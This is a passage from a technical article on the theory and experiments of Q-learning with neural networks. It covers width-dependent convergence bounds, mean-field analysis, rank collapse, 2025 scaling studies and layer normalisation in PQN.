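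For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the constant c₁ is about √(2d/π), which is 134 for the 28,224 dimensions of DQN's screen input. Using this value instead of 1 raises the required width to about 6 × 10³⁵.

Their training term can also be calculated for a fixed policy. The paper's proof bounds the noise variance by 12B² + 3 + 12 for rewards of at most 1, which is about 120,000. Using the factor 2/(1−γ) that suffices for long runs, the term is

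200 × (10,000 + 120,000)/√(5 × 10⁷) ≈ 3,700

This is below the 10,000 from predicting zero, so the training term alone has some use. But it still allows a root-mean-square error of 61, and reducing that to 1 would take about 7 × 10¹⁴ steps.

Ke and colleagues' theorem is the most sensitive to its constants. With β, λ₀ and everything else equal to 1, its width term is √(log(T/δ)/m), which is 0.21 at 512 units and falls to 0.1 at about 2,200 units, a width that would be easy to train. But β is at most 0.01, and the eigenvalue λ₀ is at most one millionth for a million state-action pairs with independent gradients. With these values, the term is at least 2 × 10⁷ at 512 units.

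### Weak bounds and unmet assumptions

A vacuous bound does not show that the network fails, because the theorems bound the worst case. The proofs allow the linearisation errors of all updates to add up in the same direction, and the weight changes to concentrate on the units where they increase the error most. In a real training run, many of these errors may cancel. An upper limit of 65,000 on the error is compatible with an actual error of 1, and DQN learned to play dozens of games with 512 units.

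This reply is right, and it applies to most of the numbers above. It also means the theorems do not explain DQN's success, since they would still hold if the same network learned nothing.

Better proofs could narrow the gap. After dividing the rewards by 100, the width terms in Cai and colleagues' bound add up to 0.25 at 512 units, or about 2,500 in the original units. Constants a few thousand times smaller would make the guarantee useful. Moving from ReLU to smooth activations has already reduced the width in the table from 10²⁰ to 10¹², ignoring the other constants.

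Neither sharper constants nor more units would make the exploration condition true for DQN. The network has one output per action, each with its own bias. For such a network, the condition requires every action to make up more than γ² = 98% of all steps, which is impossible with two or more actions. In an 18-action game with 10% random actions, DQN takes the greedy action in 90.6% of steps and each other action in about 0.6%, so even the greedy action falls short. DQN therefore has no valid β, and the value of 0.01 used above assumes, in the theorem's favour, that the condition holds.

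The data cause further problems that a wider network would not solve. An Atari game has finitely many screens, which violates the thin-band assumption of Cai and colleagues, though a proof for finitely many inputs could probably avoid that assumption. DQN's changing policy and replay buffer are more serious problems, because a mismatch between the data and the greedy policy can make even an infinitely wide network diverge.

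Meeting the exploration condition would not strengthen the bounds much. With 18 actions, the discount factor would have to be below 0.24. At γ = 0.23, values are at most 1.3, so large outputs are no longer a problem. But for an accuracy of 1% of the largest value, the formula B¹⁰/ε⁴ still gives a width of about 10¹⁶, the same width as dividing the rewards by 100 gives. The program would also give a reward five steps ahead less than a thousandth of its full weight, which is too short-sighted for most Atari games.

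## Networks whose features change during training

The theorems applied to DQN describe a network whose hidden features stay close to their random starting values. DQN trains every layer, so its features can change, which changes its kernel. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), the paper that introduced the NTK, notes that a finite network's kernel varies during training. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) states that the constant-kernel regime does not represent practical training, in which networks learn features significantly. In Q-learning, a changing kernel can remove an instability or create one.

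### How a learned feature rescues the two-state example

In the two-state example, adding a learnable number u to each state's feature φ, so that the value is w(φ+u), turns divergence into convergence. The features start at 1 and 2 and become 1+u and 2+u. With γ = 0.99, equal updating and small steps, the average changes are, up to a common factor,

dw/dt = w(0.94 + 0.93u − 0.02u²)

du/dt = w²(0.96 − 0.02u)

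Training starts at w = 1 and u = 0, and both numbers grow at first. Once u passes 47.5, the first bracket turns negative and w shrinks to zero, while u settles near 48. The features are then 49 and 50, so a correction to s₁ raises the value of s₂ by only 2% more than that of s₁, and the updates at s₂ are strong enough to pull both values down. The value of s₂ climbs from 2 to about 2,300 before falling.

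A fixed kernel gives the wrong prediction here. The initial kernel has diagonal entries 2 and 5 and off-diagonal entries 3. If it stayed fixed, the values would diverge, even though the linearised model can represent any pair of values. Instead, the kernel changes during training and the values recover, but the model ends up with nearly the same feature for both states. This is harmless only because both correct values are zero.

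### A limit in which the units keep moving

Zhang, Cai and colleagues study changing features at infinite width in *Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?* (2020). Their network has one hidden layer:

Q(x) = (α/m) Σ σ(x; θ_i)

Here θ_i contains all the weights of unit i, including its output weight. From here on, α denotes a constant that stays fixed as the width m grows. Setting α = √m would restore the 1/√m scaling of Cai and colleagues.

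An update at x with temporal-difference error δ moves unit i by (ε/α)δ∇σ(x;θ_i), where ε is a small step size. This changes the value at another input x̄ by εδK(x̄,x), where K is the average of ∇σ(x̄;θ_i)·∇σ(x;θ_i) over the units. Over 1/ε updates, each unit moves by an amount of order 1/α, or about 0.1 for α = 10, regardless of the network's width. Under the other scaling, each unit moves by about 0.01 in a network of 10,000 units and 0.001 in a network of a million, so the kernel stays nearly fixed.

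To describe infinitely many units at once, Zhang and colleagues follow the distribution ρ of their weights. A unit with weights θ moves with the velocity

g(θ;ρ) = (1/α) E[(r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)) ∇σ(s,a;θ)]

and the distribution obeys the continuity equation

∂ρ/∂t = −div(ρg)

The same equation describes how the density of a fluid changes as its particles move. Every unit is updated using the same temporal-difference errors, but each has its own gradient. In the fixed-kernel limit, an equation for the outputs is enough to describe training. Here the outputs alone don't determine how training continues, because networks with different features can compute the same function.

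### The mean-field theorem

Physicists call this kind of description a mean-field theory, because each particle interacts only with the average of all the others. The output of the infinitely wide network is α times the average of σ over ρ, so it is linear in ρ, though not in the weights. This linearity lets Zhang and colleagues reuse the one-point monotonicity argument with distributions in place of weight vectors.

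They measure the distance between two distributions by the smallest root-mean-square distance that the units must travel to turn one into the other, known as the Wasserstein-2 distance W. Let ρ* be a distribution that produces the limit point, e the difference between the current Q-function and the limit point, and β = ν/(γ+ν) the progress factor from the exploration condition. For Q-learning, the proof gives an inequality of the form

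d/dt ½W(ρ,ρ*)² ≤ −(1/α²)(βE[e²] − C/α)

The term with β is the usual progress, and the term C/α is the error from changing features. The units are nonlinear in their weights, so treating them as linear over a distance of order 1/α causes an error of order 1/α². The network's output is multiplied by α, so the resulting error in the output is of order 1/α.

The initial distance to ρ* is at most D/α, where D² measures how much the starting distribution must be reweighted to produce the limit point. Adding up the progress over a time T shows that, at the best moment of the run, the mean squared difference from the limit point is at most

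(1/β)(D²/(2T) + C/α)

Zhang and colleagues therefore obtain a rate of 1/T, down to a floor of C/(βα) that more training does not lower. Training for time T takes T/ε updates. The best moment is also hard to identify in practice because doing so requires knowing the limit point.

The theorem needs no projection ball, because the inequality implies that the units do not move away from ρ* as long as the error is above the floor. It does require bounded units with bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes ReLU. It also requires independent samples from the stationary distribution of a fixed exploration policy, though Zhang and colleagues say that the analysis extends to correlated samples.

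D must also be finite, which is not guaranteed. D² is the average of (ρ̄/ρ₀ − 1)² over the starting distribution ρ₀, where ρ̄ is a distribution that produces the limit point when α = 1. If ρ̄ is the starting Gaussian shifted by a distance of 3, D² is e⁹ − 1, or about 8,100. The network must also be able to express the limit point with α = 1, so the limit point's values can't exceed the largest output of a single unit. To represent values of 100, units must be able to output 100, and the derivative bounds inside C grow accordingly.

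The exploration condition is the one from Cai and colleagues' proof, but it must now hold for every function the infinitely wide network can express, not just those inside a ball. These functions include arbitrarily narrow bumps at one action, so by the earlier argument γ must again be below 1/√(number of actions). Zhang and colleagues call the condition strong and say they knew of no weaker one, even for linear Q-learning. Later work on linear Q-learning has found alternatives.

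Changing features don't make the condition unnecessary either. If α is large, the units hardly move at first, so a smooth network whose starting kernel resembles that of the four-state example would begin to diverge in the same way. As the errors grow, the features move more, and the fixed-kernel equation no longer reliably describes training.

### How far the units move, and why the width must be infinite

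Until the error reaches its floor of C/(βα), the distribution of the units stays within 2D/α of its starting point. A smaller α allows more movement but raises the floor.

In an invented example with C = D = 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor 1/β is at least 100, because β is at most 1−γ. Reducing each part of the bound to 0.1 then takes α = 1,000 and T = 500, and the distribution of the units moves by at most 0.002, while a typical starting weight has a size of about 1. Unlike in the fixed-kernel limit, this movement doesn't vanish as the network widens. But the bound guarantees high accuracy only when the features change very little.

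Zhang and colleagues write that the features converge to the globally optimal ones, where "optimal" is defined by the projected Bellman equation rather than by Q*, as in the theorem of Cai and colleagues.

The inequality concerns the solution of the continuity equation, so it already assumes infinite width and infinitely small steps. For a network of width m, Zhang and colleagues bound the additional error by

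B e^{BT} [√(log(m/p)/m) + √(ε(d + log(m/p)))]

where d is the number of weights per unit, p is the probability that the bound fails, and B is a constant that depends on α, γ and the activation function. The exponential allows small differences between the finite and the infinite network to compound throughout training.

In the invented example, T is 500. Even if B is only 1, e^{BT} is about 10²¹⁷, so the first term stays above 1 until the network has more than 10⁴³⁴ units. The step size must be correspondingly small. The final Q-learning theorem replaces the expression with an unspecified error that vanishes when the step size goes to zero and the width then goes to infinity. The theorem therefore gives no usable width for a practical network. It also does not support the tabular argument, because it does not show that the values of different state-action pairs become independent.

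### Do larger Q-networks diverge less?

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the tabular argument in a 2018 experiment, which did not require any of these constants. They hypothesised that "Larger, more flexible networks will diverge less easily", because a more flexible network might behave more like a table.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" reports training variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with four network sizes, four ways of computing the target, three lengths of multi-step return and seven settings for prioritised replay. This gives 336 combinations per game and, with three repetitions of each, more than 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames. The smallest network had 4 and 8 channels in its two convolutional layers and 64 units in its fully connected hidden layer. Each larger size doubled all three numbers, up to 32, 64 and 512.

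As with DQN, no correct value could exceed 100 in magnitude, so van Hasselt and colleagues counted a run as "soft divergence" if an estimate's magnitude went beyond 100. The table compares the share of these runs under plain Q-learning, which computes targets from the current network, and double Q-learning. In their version of double Q-learning, the current network picks the next action and a frozen copy evaluates it, which reduces overestimation.

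| Change | Plain Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| From small to larger networks | 53% to 67% | About 10% at all sizes |
| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | 52% to 77% | 2% to 23% |
| From 1-step to 10-step returns | 94% to 21% | Also falls |

The outcome contradicts the prediction for plain Q-learning and does not support it for double Q-learning. The other two rows fit the theory better, because prioritised replay moves the data further from a stationary distribution and a 10-step return multiplies the bootstrapped value by γ¹⁰ instead of γ.

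No run produced numbers too large for the computer to represent. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100, as in the two-state example with the learnable feature. A network with a fixed unstable kernel would not recover, so the recovery is consistent with changing features. However, the experiment did not measure the kernel, and the data also changed as the agent learned.

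Larger networks still played better. The best single configuration used plain Q-learning with 10-step returns, uniform replay and the second-largest network. Some runs with estimates around 1,000 also scored well, presumably because the errors left the ranking of the actions roughly intact.

The comparison is less decisive against width itself because all sizes used the same step size of 0.0001. The Adam optimiser moves each weight by roughly the step size, whatever the scale of its gradient. If the hidden outputs have a similar size in every network, the output layer's contribution to a single update therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of units, or eightfold from 64 to 512. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* reports that, with the standard scaling of the weights, the best learning rate shifts towards zero as width grows. Some of the extra divergence may come from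 steps that were too large for the bigger networks. The result refutes the practical claim that enlarging a Q-network at otherwise unchanged settings makes it safer, but networks of up to 512 units provide little evidence about the infinite-width limit.

*Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) summarises this experiment and two others as showing that larger networks tended to perform better but were more prone to diverge. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that simply adding parameters can still hurt the performance of value-based methods. It replaces the squared error with a classification loss, so the network predicts probabilities for ranges of values instead of a single number. With this change, performance on variants of the game Asteroids improved more reliably with network size. Both papers are evidence against the idea that size alone brings stability, and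 the second suggests that whether extra size helps can depend on the loss function.

### The loss of feature rank

A wide network can also lose much of its capacity during training. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) measured this in Q-networks using the effective rank of a matrix Φ, whose rows are the last hidden layer's outputs for a sample of state-action pairs. The singular values of Φ measure how strongly these outputs vary in each independent direction, and the effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that make up at least 99% of their sum.

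A feature matrix with 512 equal singular values has an effective rank of 507. If each singular value is 4.5% smaller than the one before, the effective rank is only about 100. The output layer takes a weighted sum of the features, so retraining it alone can fit only about as many independent patterns of values as the effective rank. To behave like a table, the network would need one pattern for every state-action pair.

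Kumar and colleagues trained DQN on fixed datasets of Atari play. After an initial learning period, the effective rank of the network's 512 features fell, often to between 20 and 100. A dataset four times as large did not prevent this. When agents collected their own data, the rank fell earlier if they made more updates per environment step, and performance generally fell as the rank did.

Several controlled comparisons, mostly in small grid worlds, point to bootstrapping as the cause:

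- Fitting the network directly to the known Q* left a much higher rank.
- Restarting the network from random weights before each round of fitting did not prevent the collapse, so poor starting weights or leftovers from old targets cannot explain it.
- Evaluating a fixed policy with bootstrapped targets still reduced the rank, so the maximum over actions is not essential.
- Training on observed sums of rewards, without bootstrapping, did not cause a collapse.

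These findings contradict the tabular argument as applied to a finite network, because the number of units in a layer does not determine how many independent values the layer can still adjust after training. The fixed-kernel theorems are unaffected, since fixed features cannot collapse. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether a wider layer retains a larger share of its rank.

Their theoretical explanation is less conclusive than the experiments. One of their two models is kernel regression with early stopping, in which each round computes

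Q_new = A(R + γPQ_old)

where R contains the rewards, P the transition probabilities under the policy, and A the effect of an incomplete fit. Starting from zero, k rounds give A(I + S + … + S^{k−1})R with S = γPA. A direction that S multiplies by 0.9 gains a total weight of 10 in this sum, while one that S multiplies by 0.5 gains only 2. Both start at 1, so the effective rank of the sum tends to fall.

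But the rank also falls in the tabular case, where A is the identity and the sum converges to (I − γP)⁻¹, the matrix that turns rewards into correct values. The rank in this model can therefore fall even when the learned values converge to the correct ones. The model's kernel also stays fixed, so the model cannot show hidden features collapsing.

The other model is a deep linear network, with at least three layers of weights and no activation functions. Its large singular values grow faster than its small ones during gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues then represent the result of each round as a compromise between fitting the targets and keeping the effective rank low. In this simplified model, the rank falls when the targets are close to the current values, as they are near the solution. They suggest that this fall in rank could prevent convergence where the theorems of Cai and colleagues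 and of Xu and Gu would predict it. The conclusion depends on the assumed preference for low rank, which they derive for linear layers but not for a general ReLU network.

Kumar and colleagues also added a penalty on the difference between the squares of the largest and smallest singular values. With 5% of the Atari replay data, this improved DQN on all 16 games tested, by a median of 74.5%. When agents collected their own data, the penalty raised the median performance of Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, by 20.6%, but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. They concluded that the penalty treats a symptom rather than the root cause.

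A later study, *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022), found the link between rank and performance in a narrow range of training settings, but the link disappeared in a broad search. Some networks with collapsed ranks performed as well as the best ones from the narrow range, and some with high ranks performed poorly. Low rank is therefore evidence that a network isn't table-like, but not that it performs poorly.

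More recent work treats rank loss as part of a wider problem called plasticity loss, in which a network gradually becomes less able to fit new targets. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes several remedies in terms of the kernel. Some reset part of the network, some add a loss that stabilises the features, and some add parameters during training to keep the kernel's rank from collapsing. The last approach does use extra parameters, but the need to add them during training suggests that starting with a large network may not be enough.

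### Kernels of trained Q-networks

Rank measures only the last hidden layer, while the kernel depends on the gradients of all the weights. Achiam and colleagues measured the kernels of untrained networks, so their results are evidence against a table-like kernel at the start of training but do not show how the kernel changes later. Tian and colleagues observed noticeable changes in the gradients of trained networks, which shows that the kernel need not stay fixed at practical widths. To test directly whether it stays fixed, one could train Q-networks of several widths and compare their kernels before and after training.

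The formula that St-Arnaud and colleagues tested on DoorKey assumes a constant kernel, so it does not cover networks whose features change during training. To keep training from collapsing, they had to restart the training schedule whenever new data arrived, so a constant kernel was not enough to make the procedure stable.

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) applies the kernel analysis late in training instead. It assumes that the kernel eventually settles into a constant "terminal" form, which may be very different from the starting one. Let X be the state-action pairs in a fixed dataset and X* the next states paired with their greedy actions. With very small steps, the temporal-difference errors diverge if the matrix

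γK(X*,X) − K(X,X)

has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. An update at a pair in the data then raises the target for some pattern of errors by more than it raises the prediction.

The same mechanism applies in the four-state example, where this test would also predict divergence if the dataset contained nine copies of each transition from states 1 and 2 for every one from states 3 and 4. The theorem does not vary the width, so it neither supports nor contradicts a prediction about wider networks. But it undermines the argument that a network is stable because it is large, since the relevant kernel is the one that training produces, and a positive eigenvalue is possible at any width.

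*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) studies churn, the unintended changes that each update causes at inputs outside the training batch, and expresses it through the network's kernel and its temporal-difference errors. Tabular Q-learning has no churn. According to *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, the method for reducing churn suppresses the kernel's off-diagonal entries. This supports one part of the tabular argument, that less interference between state-action pairs is desirable, but the method reduces interference by changing the training, not by widening the network.

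### Width in the 2025 scaling studies

Two studies from 2025 examine how more computation affects value-based methods, but only one varies the network's width. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of updates per new data point, the batch size and the learning rate. With more updates per data point, the agents needed less data to reach a given score, and this reduction followed a power law. The best batch size and learning rate fell as the number of updates per data point rose. Network size stayed constant, so these results neither support nor weaken the tabular argument.

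In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) extended this work to widths of 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. They tested BRO and SimbaV2, two continuous-control methods that train a Q-network alongside a separate policy network, on simulated robot movement tasks from two standard collections. They tried batch sizes from 4 to 4,096 and one to eight updates per data point.

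Fu and colleagues measured temporal-difference (TD) errors on the training data and on held-out transitions from the same distribution to see how well the networks generalised. In a task where a simulated humanoid crawls, both errors fell as width increased. In the narrower networks, with 256 or 512 units, larger batches reduced the training error but often left the held-out error unchanged or increased it, which they call TD-overfitting. Wider networks could use larger batches before this happened.

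The proposed explanation resembles the tabular argument. A small network has to use the same features for many transitions, so fitting some targets changes the predicted values of others, including values used in later targets. A larger batch gives a more precise gradient, which pushes the network harder towards these poor targets. A wide network can better separate its predictions for different transitions.

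One experiment tested the role of the targets with a second network, the passive critic, which learned to predict the main network's targets but had no influence on them. When the main network was narrow, even a passive critic with 2,048 units had a high held-out error. When the main network had 2,048 units, passive critics with only 512 or 1,024 units could match its targets quite well, and their held-out errors fell during training. The width of the network that produced the targets therefore mattered more than the width of the one that fitted them. The fixed-kernel theorems do not separate these two effects, because the same network produces and fits the targets.

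This is the best support among these experiments for the claim that width makes Q-learning better behaved, but it is not evidence that wide networks turn into tables. In a continuous task, a held-out state-action pair almost never occurs in the training data, so a table would leave its value unchanged. A wide network that improves on held-out transitions is therefore generalising. Fu and colleagues also note that practical networks of any size rarely fit their targets completely, because the targets keep moving.

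Small temporal-difference errors do not guarantee accurate values either. If every value in a continuing task is too high by 50 and γ = 0.99, the prediction rises by 50 and the target by 49.5, so the temporal-difference error changes by only 0.5. The study measured scores as well, and wider networks generally needed less data to reach a given one. For a model of size N trained with u updates per data point, Fu and colleagues fitted the required amount of data with the formula

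data needed = D_min + (a/u)^c₁ + (b/N)^c₂

where the constants differ between tasks. Its average relative error was 10% on the settings used for the fit and 18% on larger ones. The formula resembles a finite-time bound, with one term that shrinks with size and others that remain however large the network becomes. But it describes the data needed for a score, not the distance to Q*, and it is a fit to experiments rather than a guarantee.

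For the same amount of computation, increasing only the model size took 11% more data on average than dividing the computation optimally between size and updates. The largest usable batch also levelled off in very large models, where the number of updates per data point became the main limit. Width brought substantial gains in these experiments, but with diminishing returns.

The choice of networks limits the comparison with the experiment by van Hasselt and colleagues. Fu and colleagues used BRO and SimbaV2, which already contain regularisation that earlier researchers had designed for large Q-networks. They write that naively increasing model size often causes divergence, and they cite layer normalisation, normalised features and classification losses as ways to make larger models trainable. Because they varied the width with the regularisation in place, their experiment shows that width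 can help a stabilised network, but not that width made the network stable.

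## Layer normalisation as a route to stability

Layer normalisation is one of the stabilising methods that Fu and colleagues cite. Gallici and colleagues prove that, combined with a penalty on large weights, it makes temporal-difference learning converge on off-policy data without a target network or replay buffer. Their theorem needs no exploration condition, but it holds only above an unstated width, and above that width the network's output converges to zero for every input, whatever the rewards are.

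### A stability test for nonlinear networks

Let G(θ) be the average semi-gradient update at the weights θ,

G(θ) = E[(r + γQ(x′) − Q(x))∇Q(x)]

where x is a visited state-action pair and x′ is the next one. The Jacobian J(θ) is the matrix of derivatives of G with respect to the weights, so it describes how the average update changes when the weights move a little. The test requires J to be negative definite,

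vᵀJ(θ)v < 0

for every nonzero vector v and every θ in the allowed set, except possibly on a set of measure zero.

Suppose θ* is a fixed point, so G(θ*) = 0. For any other θ, the average update G(θ) equals the average Jacobian along the line from θ* to θ, multiplied by θ − θ*. If the test holds, G(θ) has a negative inner product with θ − θ*, so the average update points back towards θ*. This is the one-point monotonicity used in the earlier proofs, but here it does not require the network to be nearly linear in its weights.

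By Theorem 1 of the paper, the expected squared distance to θ* then tends to zero. The theorem assumes step sizes like those of Watkins and Dayan, a bounded, closed and convex set of weights, and updates that change smoothly enough with the weights and the data. The samples must be independent or come from a process that approaches its stationary distribution geometrically. The theorem gives no rate. For independent samples, though, the proof contains an inequality of the same form as the one used to prove the 1/T theorem of Ke, Wen and Zhang, so step sizes of c/t with a large enough c would give a rate of 1/T.

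The printed proof has a gap for correlated samples. Its bound on the bias shrinks geometrically with time and is zero for a run that starts in its stationary distribution, but the updates in such a run are still biased. The mixing-time argument used by Xu and Gu closes the gap.

### Two sources of instability

Let d(x) = v·∇Q(x) be the first-order change in the value of x when the weights move along v, and let δ be the temporal-difference error. Differentiating G gives

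vᵀJv = E[γd(x′)d(x) − d(x)²] + E[δ vᵀ∇²Q(x)v]

Gallici and colleagues call the first term the off-policy part and the second the nonlinear part. The off-policy part compares how far a weight change moves the targets with how far it moves the predictions. In the two-state example trained only on s₁, d is 1 at s₁ and 2 at s₂, so this part is 2γ − 1, which is positive when γ is above 1/2. When the data come from the stationary distribution of the policy being evaluated, the off-policy part is negative or zero by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as in the proof by Bhandari and colleagues.

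The nonlinear part multiplies the temporal-difference error by the network's curvature, so it is zero for a linear model. In nonlinear networks it can have either sign.

Passing the test is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. The version of the two-state example with values w(φ+u) converges but fails the test. It fails because every point with w = 0 is a fixed point, and a negative definite Jacobian allows only one.

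### What each regulariser does

Layer normalisation rescales the outputs of a hidden layer separately for each input. It subtracts the mean of the units' outputs and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant ε added to the variance to avoid division by zero. Four units with outputs 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so the normalised outputs are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Doubling all four outputs would leave the normalised outputs unchanged, apart from the effect of ε.

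Gallici and colleagues analyse the network

Q(x) = w·σ₂(LN(σ₁(Mx)))

with one hidden layer of m units, a weight matrix M, output weights w and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Their version of layer normalisation, LN, also divides by √m. The vector of normalised outputs therefore has a length of at most 1 for any input, any M and any width.

This length limit bounds the off-policy part. Consider a change v_w in the output weights only, and suppose that σ₂ has a slope of at most 1. The value at the next state then changes by at most ‖v_w‖, whichever state it is. If the prediction changes by u, the off-policy part is at most

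γ‖v_w‖u − u² ≤ (γ/2)²‖v_w‖²

because the left side is largest at u = γ‖v_w‖/2. For γ = 0.99 the limit is 0.245‖v_w‖². It does not depend on the data distribution, and because it holds for every pair x and x′, it also covers targets that use the greedy action. That is why the theorem can do without an exploration condition.

Changes to M matter less in a wide network. The gradient with respect to M shrinks like 1/√m, and its contribution to the off-policy part is of order 1/m according to the paper's Lemma 2. The proof omits the products of changes in w with changes in M, which are of order 1/√m, but these also vanish as the width grows. The nonlinear part is also of order 1/√m, because the temporal-difference error stays bounded while the second derivatives shrink.

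Layer normalisation thus limits the off-policy part but can leave it positive. An ℓ² penalty, which pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, removes the remainder. The regularised update subtracts κ(γ/2)²w from the update of w and (κ−1)M from the update of M, for some κ > 1. (The paper writes η for κ. With a steeper σ₂, its maximum slope multiplies γ/2.) Adding everything up gives

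vᵀJv ≤ −(κ−1)[(γ/2)²‖v_w‖² + ‖v_M‖²] + O(‖v‖²/√m)

where v_M is the change in M. Theorem 2 states that there is some finite width k′ such that the regularised update passes the stability test at every width above k′.

The four-state example shows why the penalty is needed. All its inputs have gradients of the same length, yet the errors grow. Output weights on normalised features with the same kernel would diverge in the same way if M stayed fixed. An ℓ² penalty of strength c subtracts c from the growth rate of 0.0083, so any c above 0.0083 restores stability. For γ = 0.9, the theorem's penalty on w would be more than 0.2025, at least 24 times that threshold.

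### How wide the network must be

Theorem 2 gives no value for k′, so we cannot tell whether it covers a network with 512 units. The bounds in its proof suggest that k′ is very large. Suppose γ = 0.99, κ = 2, ε = 10⁻⁵, the inputs have length 1, both activations have slopes of at most 1, and w has length at most 100, so that the values can reach 100. The temporal-difference error can then be as large as 200, and the mixed second derivative with respect to w and M can reach 1/√(mε), or 316/√m. The penalty is guaranteed to outweigh the product of the two only if that product is below γ/2. This requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ units, although a sharper proof might need far fewer.

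Standard layer normalisation lacks the extra factor of 1/√m, so its outputs have a length of about √m. The same argument then leaves a possible off-policy remainder of γ²m/4 (125 for 512 units) instead of γ²/4. The mixed second derivative also no longer shrinks with width.

The paper's appendix on related work argues that *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* relies on a kernel that exists only at infinite width, an assumption that "will never hold in practice", and misses the nonlinear part of the instability. It also rejects that paper's claim that layer normalisation alone is enough for stability, because the off-policy bound has a positive remainder.

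According to the same appendix, analysis of pure temporal-difference learning with general nonlinear functions and correlated data is lacking. The appendix does not discuss Cai and colleagues or Xu and Gu, who analysed neural networks on correlated data, though only with weights that stay near their starting values. Theorem 2 is closer to these results than the criticism suggests. The theorem's nonlinear part vanishes because the second derivatives of wide networks shrink, which also keeps their kernels constant. The theorem applies to finite networks, but only those above the unknown k′.

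### Convergence to zero

Gallici and colleagues do not mention that their theorem also determines the solution. A negative definite Jacobian allows only one fixed point in a convex set, since the average update at a second one would have to point towards the first and could not be zero. But setting all the weights to zero always gives a fixed point. If M = 0, all hidden units have the same output, and subtracting the mean leaves zero, so w receives no gradient. If w = 0, M receives no gradient either, and the penalty is zero at this point too. Above the width k′, training therefore converges to Q = 0 for every possible reward function. (Excluding zero from the allowed weights does not help. The theorem also applies to a larger set that contains zero, so a wide enough network has no other fixed point to converge to.)

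A symmetry argument leads to the same conclusion. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves Q unchanged, so applying the swap to a fixed point also gives a fixed point. If there is only one fixed point, the swap must leave it unchanged, so all hidden units must have identical weights. Their outputs are then identical, and layer normalisation turns them into zeros.

The penalty on M causes this collapse. As the network widens, the gradient that could keep M large shrinks like 1/√m, while the penalty does not weaken. M therefore shrinks until the variance of the hidden outputs is far below ε, and the normalised outputs shrink too.

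*On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) proves a different kind of uniqueness, that of the equilibrium distribution of units in an infinitely wide two-layer network. Swapping two units does not change this distribution, so uniqueness does not force the units to be identical. With noise and regularisation, training converges exponentially to a single equilibrium if the pull towards the solution for frozen targets is stronger than the effect of moving the targets. The paper bounds the equilibrium's distance from the unregularised values and extends the argument to a softened form of off-policy Q-learning, but gives no guarantee for finite width.

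### What a weaker penalty costs

Gallici and colleagues recommend using ℓ² regularisation sparingly, at first only on the output weights, and warn that a large penalty pulls the fixed point towards zero. Regularising in this way avoids the collapse of M, but the update is then no longer the one in Theorem 2.

Even a penalty on the output weights alone can change the values considerably. Suppose a task has one state and one action, the reward is 1 at every step, and the normalised output has length 1. With a penalty of strength c, the learned value satisfies 1 + γw − w − cw = 0, so

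w = 1/(1 − γ + c)

For γ = 0.99, the correct value is 100. A penalty of 0.01 reduces it to 50, and the theorem's minimum penalty of 0.245 reduces it to 3.9. The penalty acts like a lower discount factor, as in Lim and Lee's analysis of the tabular case.

Off-policy data can make the result worse. Manek and Kolter (2022), in *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, give a three-state linear example with γ = 0.99 whose features can represent the correct values almost exactly. For some data distributions, the fixed point is no closer to the correct values than predicting zero, however strong the penalty. When the three states make up 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 of the data, the fixed point's error grows without limit as the penalty approaches 0.0634. Manek and Kolter found similar failures in a neural network trained on nine states.

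Even without any penalty, a convergent algorithm can reach the wrong values. Gallici and colleagues note that a fixed point of temporal-difference learning can differ from the true Q-function. Their stability test checks only whether the weights converge.

### Baird's counterexample

To test the theory, Gallici and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer of 16 units on Baird's counterexample. Layer normalisation with a small ℓ² penalty stabilised learning. Most of the effect came from layer normalisation, while the penalty alone made relatively little difference. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* likewise reports that mild regularisation without a target network did not stabilise standard linear methods on this example.

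The experiment shows that layer normalisation can help at a small width, but the theorem gives no value for k′ that the experiment could check. The experiment also can't show how much the penalty might reduce accuracy, because all rewards in Baird's example are zero, so the correct values are zero and the penalty pulls the network towards them.

### PQN on Atari

The practical algorithm is PQN (parallelised Q-network). On Atari, it plays 128 copies of a game at once for 32 steps each, which produces 4,096 transitions. It trains twice on these transitions in 32 small batches, then discards the transitions. It has no target network and no large replay buffer.

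PQN's targets are λ-returns, which mix observed rewards with the network's estimates over several steps:

R_t = r_t + γ[λR_{t+1} + (1−λ) max Q(s_{t+1},a′)]

With λ = 0 this is the ordinary one-step target. PQN uses λ = 0.65, which performed much better in tests on ten games. Over a long sequence with γ = 0.99, the estimated values have a total weight of 0.99 × 0.35/(1 − 0.99 × 0.65) = 0.972 in the target, compared with 0.99 for one-step targets, so errors in the estimates feed back less strongly.

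The table compares PQN with Rainbow and with PPO, a widely used method that trains a policy directly on fresh data. Scores are percentages of human performance, and the ten-game score estimates the median over all 57 games.

| Method | Frames | Hours per game | Updates | Score, 10 games | Median, 57 games | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 200 million | 2.5 | 780,000 | 165 | – | – |
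| PQN | 200 million | 1 | 780,000 | 191 | – | – |
| PQN | 400 million | 2 | 1.4 million | 243 | 245 | 40 |
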